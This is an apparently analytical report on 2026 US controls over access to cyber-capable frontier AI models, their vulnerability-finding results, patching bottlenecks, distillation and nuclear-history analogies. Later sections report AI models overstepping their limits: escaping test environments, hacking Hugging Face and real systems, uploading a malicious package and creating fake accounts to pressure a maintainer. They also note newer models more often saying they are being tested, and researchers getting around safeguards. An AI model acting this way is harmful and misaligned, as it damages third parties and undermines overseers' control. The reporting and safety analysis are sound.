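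The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether a new model counted as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency would decide, using a classified test of the model's hacking ability. The developer could then let the government use the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could work with officials to select those partners.

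The order stated that the purpose of selecting trusted partners was to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but it did not define a trusted partner or set criteria for choosing one. In a separate section, Trump told officials to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. He also specified that the section on frontier models did not authorise requiring a licence to release them.

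Ten days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence under a different law before any foreign national could use its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models. The requirement applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

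The dispute began when an American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The method gave access to abilities such as finding unknown flaws and writing exploits for them. In his letter, Lutnick warned that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to a Reuters report cited in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026). Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

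On 26 June, Lutnick eased the order by exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A foreign engineer at an approved American power company could now use Mythos 5, while a power company in an allied country still had to wait. The exemptions did not cover Fable 5. Commerce ended the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

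### Legal objections

Commerce often sends chipmakers private letters like this, telling them to get a licence before dealing with a particular customer in China. The lawyers who examined the Anthropic letter objected mainly that it went much further than those letters.

Mayer Brown, an international law firm, pointed out that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration had declined to enforce, covered only model weights. Commerce had also held for years that using software over the internet is not an export if the user gets neither the technology nor the source code. It said so in formal opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and companies relied on them. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

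Commerce also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in specific countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown accepted that public reports of the models' abilities gave the department some factual basis for its concern. But a risk from Chinese and Russian military intelligence is a weak reason to cut off a Canadian or British company.

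Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Withdrawing the order let Legion's staff use the model again but did not settle whether Commerce had the power to issue it.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* adds that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons, so outsiders could not tell why it had singled out Anthropic. The Department of War had named the company a supply chain risk in February, and some people suspected a grudge. OpenAI's release of its new GPT-5.6 models on 26 June is some evidence against this. At the government's request, OpenAI released them only to a small group of partners, whose names it gave to officials. Officials were therefore worried about more than one company's models, although OpenAI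 got a request and Anthropic got an order.

### The unpublished framework

In mid-July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which organisations could use the newest models. One person said that AI companies would need explicit government approval for each partner. A White House official denied this, saying decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". CNBC's report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cast doubt on the future of Glasswing and Daybreak.

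The sources were anonymous, and CNBC attributed some of the strongest claims to one person. But the official's denial is hard to reconcile with June, when Anthropic could not give anyone Mythos 5 until Commerce allowed it. A company that has just been through this has good reason to clear its list of partners with the government, even under a voluntary system.

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On 4 August White House staff went through the framework with AI companies, but decided not to publish it. The June order had made the test for covered models secret, but not the framework. An official told Axios that something being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*,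 2026).

People briefed at the meetings leaked some of the framework's contents to Axios. They said it covers closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. It does not clearly define state-of-the-art abilities or a national security risk. During the 30-day review, developers would store the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit their own employees' access. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) could not establish who the trusted partners would be, or whether any foreign government could become one.

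Companies wanted to join the trusted partner programme anyway. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". As of 10 September, the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

At the end of that month, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a joint commitment with Trump. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the commitment focuses on independent audits and internal controls. These could make the companies more careful with their models, but they do not set out how a hospital or a foreign government can become a trusted partner.

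The companies kept running their own access programmes. Anthropic introduced its three tiers for security professionals in October, and OpenAI announced its work with NATO in November. As of December 2026, a defender who wants a less restricted model still applies to a company. How far the government influences the company's decision is much less clear, especially for models that are not available to the public.

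### Who was left out, and what the critics said

Most countries have no organisation in Glasswing, since Anthropic's partners were based in somewhat more than 15 countries in June. The governments and agencies that OpenAI has named are all American allies or, in Ukraine's case, a close partner. Access has also been uncertain for some allies. For two weeks in June their companies, like Chinese ones, could not use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, and they then had to wait while approved American organisations got access first. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that allied governments outside the process would have to guess how the administration meant to carry out its policy.

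The main risk of excluding foreign customers is that they turn to another supplier, as some buyers of reactors did in the 1970s. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which nearly matched the best American models and, CNBC reported, beat them on at least one benchmark. Sacks, the former White House adviser, called this "concerning" and said that other countries would not follow American rules if the United States bogged itself down. Sacks had opposed strict rules from the start, but the comparison with reactors is fair. An organisation that cannot get an American model can use a Chinese one, though the Chinese model may be less capable and no American company could monitor its use.

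Small defenders were left out in a different way. No rule excluded a rural hospital or a town's water company, but they will rarely be chosen when selection is based on how many people an attack could harm. They also find it hardest to meet security requirements. They still benefit when a large supplier repairs the software they use, as long as they install the patch. They benefit much less if their weakness is a system that its maker no longer supports or a mistake in their own network setup. The June order mentioned these organisations by name, which suggests that officials knew about the gap.

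Smaller AI companies objected to the framework. Only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed it, according to a source in Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Smaller labs and those that publish their models feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Some people saw an advantage for these labs, because companies trying to catch up would face fewer obstacles if their models were not reviewed. Both effects are possible, since a bank choosing a supplier may care a great deal about approval, while a small developer racing to release a model may care more about avoiding a month's delay.

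Leaving out open models also makes the framework less protective. Several of the models that most worry Washington are open models from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and anyone can download them. The government could not have made those companies submit to a voluntary American review, but it could have tested their models itself after release. Axios reports only that the framework does not restrict open models once they are released.

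Critics with very different politics objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules for advanced AI, compared the framework to a rulebook for protecting the public and said it could not work if only technology companies knew its contents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than the Biden administration's approach. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a coalition from the left and the right was asking the White House to publish the document.

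The administration has a reasonable case for keeping part of the process secret. If it published the test for dangerous models, developers could tune a model to score just below the limit, and foreign governments would learn what American officials can measure. Publishing the criteria for trusted partners doesn't carry these risks. A hospital that knew the required security standard could work towards it, and a rejected applicant could see whether officials had treated it like other applicants. Publishing a full list of partners would be riskier, because attackers would know whose logins were worth stealing.

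Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, wants these models overseen by a civilian agency whose decisions people can see and question. The bill would move oversight away from the national security agencies that shaped the June framework. It had not become law by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

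## What AI access programmes have delivered and what has leaked

Within about six weeks of Project Glasswing's launch, Anthropic's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Programmers have repaired only a small share of the AI-discovered flaws that outsiders can count. Models that anyone can download are catching up with the restricted ones, and AI models have broken into real organisations' systems during tests.

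### What the partners found

The figure of 10,000 covers flaws rated high or critical, the top two levels of severity. Anthropic reported in May that most partners had each found hundreds. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

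The totals later grew much larger. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. Anthropic's scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws have so far been rated high or critical.

Anthropic got the 129,000 from a survey that only some partners answered. It called the figure an undercount and expected the true impact to be "at least five times higher" (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, 2026). That is a risky extrapolation, because partners who had used the model heavily may have been more likely to reply. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that fewer than half of the partners surveyed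 disclosed how many flaws they had patched.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and repair flaws in their own products without telling anyone, so only the open-source work can be measured. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complains that Anthropic is asking for trust while withholding details, and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models.

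The complaint about secrecy is fair, although Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws. The claim about the model is harder to accept. XBOW, a security company that tested Mythos Preview on attacks against websites, called it a "significant step up over all existing models". Britain's AI Security Institute found that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

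### From found to fixed

Anthropic scans open-source software for flaws, reports them to the people who maintain each program, and publishes running totals. By 2 November, it had listed 37,966 candidate flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms it hired had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects and knew of patches for 629.

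By 9 November, VulnCheck, a company that sells information about which flaws matter most to defenders, had found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the public register of known flaws, about 0.5 per cent of all those published in 2026. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts the number of repaired flaws at 217, much lower than the 629 in the summary on Anthropic's site. VulnCheck took its figure from a ledger on the same site that lists the flaws one by one.

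| What was counted | Number | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws found by the first partners, to 22 May | Over 10,000 | Partners and Anthropic |
| Verified flaws found by partners, April to July | At least 129,000 | Some partners, in Anthropic's survey |
| Candidate flaws in open-source software, to 2 November | 37,966 | Anthropic, from its models' output |
| Candidates confirmed as real | 6,009 of 6,376 reviewed | Security firms hired by Anthropic |
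| Flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 | Anthropic |
| Reported flaws patched | 629 in the summary, 217 in the ledger | Anthropic |
| Registered flaws credited to Anthropic, to 9 November | 442, of which attackers had used two | VulnCheck |

VulnCheck compares the 217 repairs with all 37,966 candidates and calls the result a staggering failure. This is too harsh, because nobody had yet told the maintainers about most of the candidates. Maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them, according to Anthropic's higher figure, or 4 per cent according to the ledger. In May the share was about 6 per cent (97 of 1,596), according to totals quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By the higher figure, the share has since doubled, but the number of reported flaws still waiting for a patch has also risen, from about 1,500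 to about 4,500.

The quality of the findings is also in dispute. Reviewers hired by Anthropic judged 94 per cent of the flaws they checked to be real. But the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic. They had accepted six as minor flaws and were still assessing the other nine.

The two results differ partly because the curl reports came through a newer service in which no person checks them first. Anthropic's reviewers also count a bug as real even if the maintainers don't plan to fix it, for example because an attacker could hardly ever reach the faulty code. The 94 per cent therefore overstates how many reports are useful. The curl figures come from one project and 34 reports, so they are a weak guide to the rest.

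### Why repair became the bottleneck

Finding a software flaw is now often the quickest step in fixing it. Someone then has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, check that nobody has already repaired it and write a report. The maintainers design a patch and test whether it breaks anything else. Finally, everyone who runs the software has to install the patch. Careful organisations test it on their own systems first, which is sensible given that a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world in 2024.

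The first shortage was of people who could check the findings. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026) reported over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which its reviewers had checked about 6,000. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, were also overloaded. They were already sorting through large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports from other people, and by May some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch.

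Anthropic has since passed more of the checking on to maintainers. Of the 5,087 flaws it had reported by November, 3,225 went to maintainers without an independent review, in some cases at their request. Its newer service, OSS Scanner, sends unreviewed reports to any eligible project that signs up. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed, and recommends the service to those that can keep up with serious reports. That leaves out projects that are behind on repairs, where attackers have the most unfixed flaws to exploit.

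Delay also gives attackers time to find the same flaws independently, as other researchers may already be doing. VulnCheck found that the ledger listed two duplicates in September and 1,670 in November, and takes this as a sign that other people are finding flaws that are still in the queue. Some of the increase may be bookkeeping, since Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches.

Companies have repaired their own code much faster than open-source maintainers have repaired theirs. Customers used Claude Security, which runs on a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. Anthropic says this is because the customers were fixing software they controlled, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. For these repairs, having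 people free to do the work mattered more than having the most powerful model.

AI models can also write patches, and by June many Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview to do so. Researchers at the password company 1Password tested two models available to vetted users, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, by asking them to patch six serious and complicated flaws with varying instructions and amounts of help. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet report in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that the models rarely closed every route an attacker could take without also changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the cause of the flaw in place.

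They conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to do damage than to fix the flaw, and that skilled engineers still need to supervise it. They chose hard cases, so the models would probably do better on simpler flaws, and both companies have since released stronger models. Even so, a bad patch can be worse than none if the owner believes it fixed the flaw.

### Who gained beyond the partners

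People who have never heard of these programmes also benefit from patches to shared software. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, security software used by billions of devices. An attacker could have used it to forge a website's proof of identity and put up a perfect copy of a bank's site. The maintainers have patched it, although many of those devices may get the update late or never. Patches reach Firefox users more easily because the browser normally updates itself.

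OpenAI reports similar results. Its GPT-6 model found at least 81 new flaws in Firefox and wrote exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. Both projects have patched all of these flaws, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026). These are OpenAI's own figures, and it described only the Firefox flaws as new, so people may already have known about some of the others. Even so, the patches suggest that large projects with many paid programmers can handle a number of findings that would overwhelm a small project.

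Information about flaws spread more slowly at first. Glasswing's original rules limited what partners could tell outsiders, on the grounds that sharing could make them targets. Representative Josh Gottheimer and others objected that this disadvantaged smaller organisations. In May Anthropic changed the rules to let partners share important findings outside the programme, according to Quartz (2026).

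Many defenders lacked the staff to use even the help they were offered. Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon, who helped to develop the idea of differential access, call these "trailing-edge organizations" and give hospitals, utilities and port authorities as examples. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) explains that they run old systems that are hard to interrupt and compete with banks for the same few specialists. Until now, many have been protected mainly by the shortage of skilled human attackers. A hospital would also need people to supervise an AI tool and fit it in without disrupting care. Without such staff, access to a model could go unused, as many of the research reactors did.

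In August more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed an open letter asking for tools, money and hands-on support for critical infrastructure (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*). The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says small businesses and open-source programmers also need help, and its *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* asks Congress to pay for some of the work.

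In October Anthropic started a programme that sends engineers to work on site with infrastructure operators, and it opened its broadest tier of trusted access to regional hospitals and town utilities. These steps came six months after the first partners got the model, and it is too early to judge them. The US health research agency ARPA-H is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment. The tools are tested on digital copies of hospitals. Tools like these are closer to what regional hospitals and town utilities need than access to a model.

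### Whether any of this prevented attacks

Nobody can yet say how many attacks these programmes prevented. Of the 442 registered flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, attackers are known to have used two, one in the publishing system Ghost and one in a file-sharing program. VulnCheck's wider study of the first half of 2026 found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws found by AI. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them.

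A low number could mean that the flaws were never much use to attackers, or that defenders repaired them in time. VulnCheck favours the first explanation. But attackers use only about one per cent of all flaws, however they are found, so the figures don't show that the AI findings were especially trivial. The figures also leave out flaws that partners repaired quietly. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know which flaws attackers would have found on their own.

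Anthropic gives one example of its model directly helping to prevent a loss. Mythos Preview helped staff at a partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Because this was fraud detection, it is not evidence about the value of finding flaws.

Anthropic's count of patched flaws also doesn't show whether users have installed the fixes. It counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers have released a fix, and it warns that the fix may not be widely installed. Its policy is normally to publish the details 90 days after reporting a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. Publication makes anyone who has not updated easier to attack. In October Anthropic (2026) admitted, "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk."

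### Use by people outside the list

Outsiders can try to get restricted abilities by bypassing a public model's safeguards, as researchers did before the June export order. If Anthropic was right that rival models had the same weaknesses, the order punished one company for a general problem. Vetting partners would then also offer less protection than it seems to, because anyone who fails the vetting can try to bypass a public model's safeguards instead.

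Anthropic has since published a test of its blocks on 50 attack tasks. The public version of Claude Opus 5.5 refused every task at the first request. The version for defensive users was blocked on 46. The version for vetted attack testers was blocked on none and completed 34, the same number as the model completed without safeguards. The public result is reassuring about people who simply ask, but it is weaker evidence about someone determined to get around the blocks.

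The results for the testers' version mean that Anthropic depends on vetting and monitoring for anyone it admits to that tier, although some destructive actions remain blocked. A stolen login for that tier would be very valuable. Members must let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse. OpenAI added identity checks and account security requirements for GPT-6 Cyber in November. The companies are best placed to know how often outsiders have used a partner's access, because they hold the logs.

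Monitoring also makes some partners uneasy. In autumn OpenAI told members of one of its security programmes that it would use data from their personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Some feared that OpenAI would learn from their work and compete with them. The company then said that members could still opt out of model training and that it would use the data only to prevent abuse.

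### Distillation and the models that follow

Someone who wants these abilities permanently can try to copy them. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is not in itself illegal, and companies commonly use it on their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing products.

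It is unclear how much the copying helped Chinese developers. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), Reuters quotes an unnamed American official saying that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither account is conclusive, because the official's government was defending export controls and the developers have reason to understate how much they relied on American models. The accusation also concerned American models in general. A model with a few hundred vetted users should be harder to distil, since the developer can watch each of them, but Ee and Kraprayoon call distillation "profoundly difficult to stop".

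Attackers can also wait for a comparable model whose weights are public, since nobody can vet or monitor its users. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated in October that the best open-weight models performed as well in cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). This lag is a rough guide to real attacks, which also depend on the attacker's tools and skill.

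Other estimates are similar. In June, Ee and Kraprayoon used past trends to estimate a lag of about eight months, which is within the range Anthropic had predicted for its rivals. CSIS reported that most assessments expected China to have such abilities within slightly less than a year, if it did not already. It added that users can easily remove an open-weight model's safeguards.

The defenders' head start lasts only until open models catch up. If open models were six to eight months behind Mythos Preview, announced in April, attackers could first download a comparable model between October and December. At the start of November, maintainers had not yet patched about 4,500 of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and another 28,000 or so possible flaws had been neither reviewed nor reported. The first partners had time to repair much of their own software, but the head start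 was probably too short for open-source software.

### Models that broke into real systems

Models have also attacked outsiders without anyone asking them to. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from the closed environments where the company was testing them and hacked into part of Hugging Face, a large online library of AI models and code. Customers have since worried that a model used to test their own network could hack into someone else's.

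Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents between July and September. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models broke into real systems, and one of them, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and given too little weight to signs that the targets were real. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

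A case at Britain's AI Security Institute suggests that these incidents had causes beyond testers making mistakes and models believing what they had been told. In a July test with internet access switched on and cyber safeguards switched off, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on the project's maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, even though, when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

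Vetting the recipient does not deal with this hazard. An honest power company with access to the least restricted models could accidentally attack a third party's systems if it defined the limits of its test badly. The organisations with this access also test power grids and flight systems, where a model straying beyond its target could do the most damage.

Developers are trying to train the behaviour out. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident to keep it within the systems a customer has authorised. The British institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often in its scenario. But their outputs also mentioned more often that they were being tested, so they may be less cautious when they treat a target as real.

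## Which nuclear lessons carry over to AI: testing the comparison

Researchers disagree about whether nuclear history is any guide to AI. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that it is a poor one. They think the differences outweigh the one useful similarity they accept, that both technologies depend on scarce physical inputs. Nuclear weapons need bomb material, and AI needs large numbers of specialised chips that only a few countries can make.

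Klyman and Piliero see a sharp line between peaceful and military nuclear work but none in AI, where a system that helps a scientist design a drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve toxin. Reactors, fuel and centrifuges are bulky, so intelligence agencies can notice them crossing borders, but anyone can copy a published AI model and cheaply train away its safeguards. Private firms also lead in AI. They built 51 notable models in 2023, while governments built two. Klyman and Piliero therefore want governments to agree on how they will use AI, since they cannot stop it from spreading. One precedent they cite is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which limited how close US and Soviet forces would operate to each other but not what ships the two countries could build.

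The line between peaceful and military nuclear technology was never as sharp as Klyman and Piliero suggest. They describe bomb-grade enrichment and reprocessing as having no peaceful purpose, but civil operators have used both bomb-grade uranium and reprocessed plutonium as reactor fuel. Their point about copying is stronger, but it applies mainly to models with public weights, and the models that Anthropic and OpenAI share with defenders don't have public weights.

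AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that even one old, crude nuclear weapon changes a country's standing, whereas AI has no such threshold, because a better model is simply more useful than a worse one. This affects how researchers can measure the results of sharing, since nobody will be able to list the attackers who acquired cyber-capable AI in the way that Kroenig listed the countries that acquired the bomb.

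### What a comparison is for

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 studies that draw on nuclear history for advice about AI. She accepts that the technologies differ in many ways, but argues that critics overlook most of the comparison's uses. Some researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence to describe rivalry between AI powers. Others look for mistakes to avoid. One study blames the failure of the Baruch Plan on Soviet suspicion that it would lock in the American lead, and warns that an AI agreement with the same effect would look just as unfair to rivals. Others note that governments seriously discussed international control in the 1940s, which makes ambitious proposals for AI easier to raise. Hatz also counts it as a lesson when a nuclear policy would fail for AI because the technologies differ.

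This is a good reply, but if similarities and differences both count as lessons, no evidence could show that the comparison is useless. Researchers can avoid this by taking specific lessons from the nuclear record and stating in advance what would show each one to be wrong. Hatz also notes that history happened only once, so nobody can see how events would have gone under another policy.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) models a proposal for AI on Eisenhower's programme. Member countries would regulate their own most advanced AI to prevent catastrophes and share its benefits widely, especially with poorer countries. They would also keep advanced chips and cloud computing from countries that refused to join, much as nuclear suppliers restrict highly enriched uranium. The benefits would compensate members for the burden of regulation, and the controls would stop outsiders from undercutting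 them.

O'Keefe's package improves on the 1950s programme because countries would have to accept the rules to get the benefits. Under the earlier programme, the United States signed dozens of agreements before it had inspected anything. O'Keefe admits that chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. AI also has no equivalent of weapons-grade material, which is a harder problem because a bargain of this kind has to define what recipients must give up. Hatz and a co-author suggest that developers agree in advance which dangerous abilities would require them to stop, and continue development until tests detect one.

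Chips for Peace is mainly about who can build advanced AI. The 2026 programmes are about who can use a model that already exists, so the closest nuclear comparison is the supply of reactors and fuel. Six lessons from the history of that supply are specific enough to test.

### Motive and security as well as alliance

American officials in the 1950s chose recipients based largely on their alliances and the rivalry with Moscow. Fuhrmann's results suggest that a supplier should also consider why a government might want a weapon, and Pakistan's use of stolen centrifuge designs suggests that it should consider who might steal the technology.

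Both questions apply to AI. Security services are the difficult case because they defend networks but also have a use for unrepaired flaws. In 2017, hacking tools belonging to the US National Security Agency leaked, and attackers used them in WannaCry and NotPetya. According to *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* (Krishnan, 2026), these attacks shut down hospitals, crippled shipping companies and caused $10 billion of damage. A test based on alliance would not have excluded the agency, because it is part of the US government.

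Nationality is an even cruder test. The June 2026 export order cut off foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for companies by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, AI developers and their customers now need to consider whether to check users' nationality. They would learn almost nothing from this check about whether a user's account was easy to steal.

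The 1950s programme had embassies and an intelligence service that could help it judge a recipient's intentions, but it made little use of them for this. An AI company knows more about the technology but is much less able to investigate a foreign organisation. Its partners may also be its customers, which gives it a reason to overlook doubts. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) worries about how few people make these decisions and compares the heads of the leading AI companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. In both cases, one person's decision could eventually harm millions.

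The comparison with a launch order fits the public release of a model better than the choice of a few hundred partners, because that choice is easier to reverse. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks, and the comparison still supports that view. The US government could publish criteria for trusted partners without other countries' agreement.

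This lesson would be wrong if leaks and misuse were as common among partners with good security and no motive to attack as among other partners. Only the companies have the records to check this. They could publish the number of incidents for each type of partner without naming anyone.

### Supplying a service

Sensitive nuclear help had the strongest statistical link to countries getting the bomb, so it was safer to supply reactor fuel and keep control of the plants that make it, as the United States usually tried to do.

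AI suppliers can apply this lesson more fully than nuclear suppliers could. A model's weights are like the enrichment plant, and the answers it sends over the internet are like the fuel. Fuel customers held physical material that inspectors checked only from time to time, whereas an AI supplier can see every request as it arrives.

O'Keefe arrived at a similar principle by asking what would happen if a country broke the agreement. Under a badly designed scheme, the country could leave with the chips and model weights it had received. The risk varies among the ways of sharing benefits that O'Keefe lists. A supplier can end subsidised access to a model at any time. It cannot recover cash that a country has spent, and it can recover computing capacity only if the machines are somewhere it controls.

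The main drawback is the recipient's dependence on the supplier. Argentina chose reactors that run on natural uranium partly to avoid relying on anyone's enriched fuel. In June 2026, users of Fable 5 everywhere lost access for more than two weeks because of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. Fortune (2026) reports that when the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. A foreign hospital or ministry may reasonably doubt that its own interests will always count.

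Remote supply also does not separate attack from defence, because the same model does both. The supplier can only block some requests, and Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the company is still trying to reduce how often its public models block harmless programming requests by mistake. Running the model for customers and giving them only the results leaves them little chance to misuse it, but the supplier has to do much more of the work.

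Two findings would count against this lesson. The first is that someone could copy a model's hacking ability from the answers a single vetted partner could collect without attracting attention, which would make remote access nearly as risky as handing over the weights. The second is that many important defenders can't use a remote service, for example because they have deliberately disconnected their control networks from the internet. These defenders would need a copy of the model on site or someone else to do the testing.

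### Knowledge that nobody can recall

Nuclear suppliers could not take back what they had told the world at Geneva, and they recovered only part of the fuel they had shipped. Secrets were also hard to keep, and Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its security. Hatz cites a study of the project by the philosopher Toby Ord, who concludes that rival AI teams would stay close behind a leader even if the leader guarded its ideas as carefully as Los Alamos did.

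AI should be even harder to contain than nuclear technology. Sherman (2026) observes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls have historically worked far worse on software and data than on physical goods. Leaks can also come from the supplier as well as the recipient. According to Krishnan, Anthropic accidentally exposed Mythos in a publicly accessible data store before it was ready to announce the model.

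But leaked cyber knowledge loses its value much faster than nuclear knowledge. Patches disable exploits, and a stolen model becomes less valuable once anyone can download an equally good one. Pakistan's stolen centrifuge designs were useful for decades, while a thief who copied Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have been roughly half a year ahead of the public.

The harm from a leak therefore depends on how much of the supplier's lead remains, so a leak in the first month matters much more than one in the sixth. But half a year is long enough for a capable group to break into many systems and hide there, and patching afterwards does not remove the intruders. Suppliers are right to assume they cannot recall what has leaked, but they can try to make it obsolete by getting flaws repaired quickly.

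The assumption would be too pessimistic if suppliers could make stolen copies useless. O'Keefe mentions research on chips that would not work outside an approved setting, but nobody yet knows how well they would withstand a determined attacker. Thieves could also run a stolen model on other chips, so this protection would work only if nearly all suitable chips had it.

### Conditions that someone can check

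India's "peaceful" nuclear explosion showed that a vague promise did little to restrain the country that made it. The American demand that South Korea give up a French reprocessing plant worked better, because American officials could easily see whether the sale went ahead and could threaten to withhold a loan that South Korea needed.

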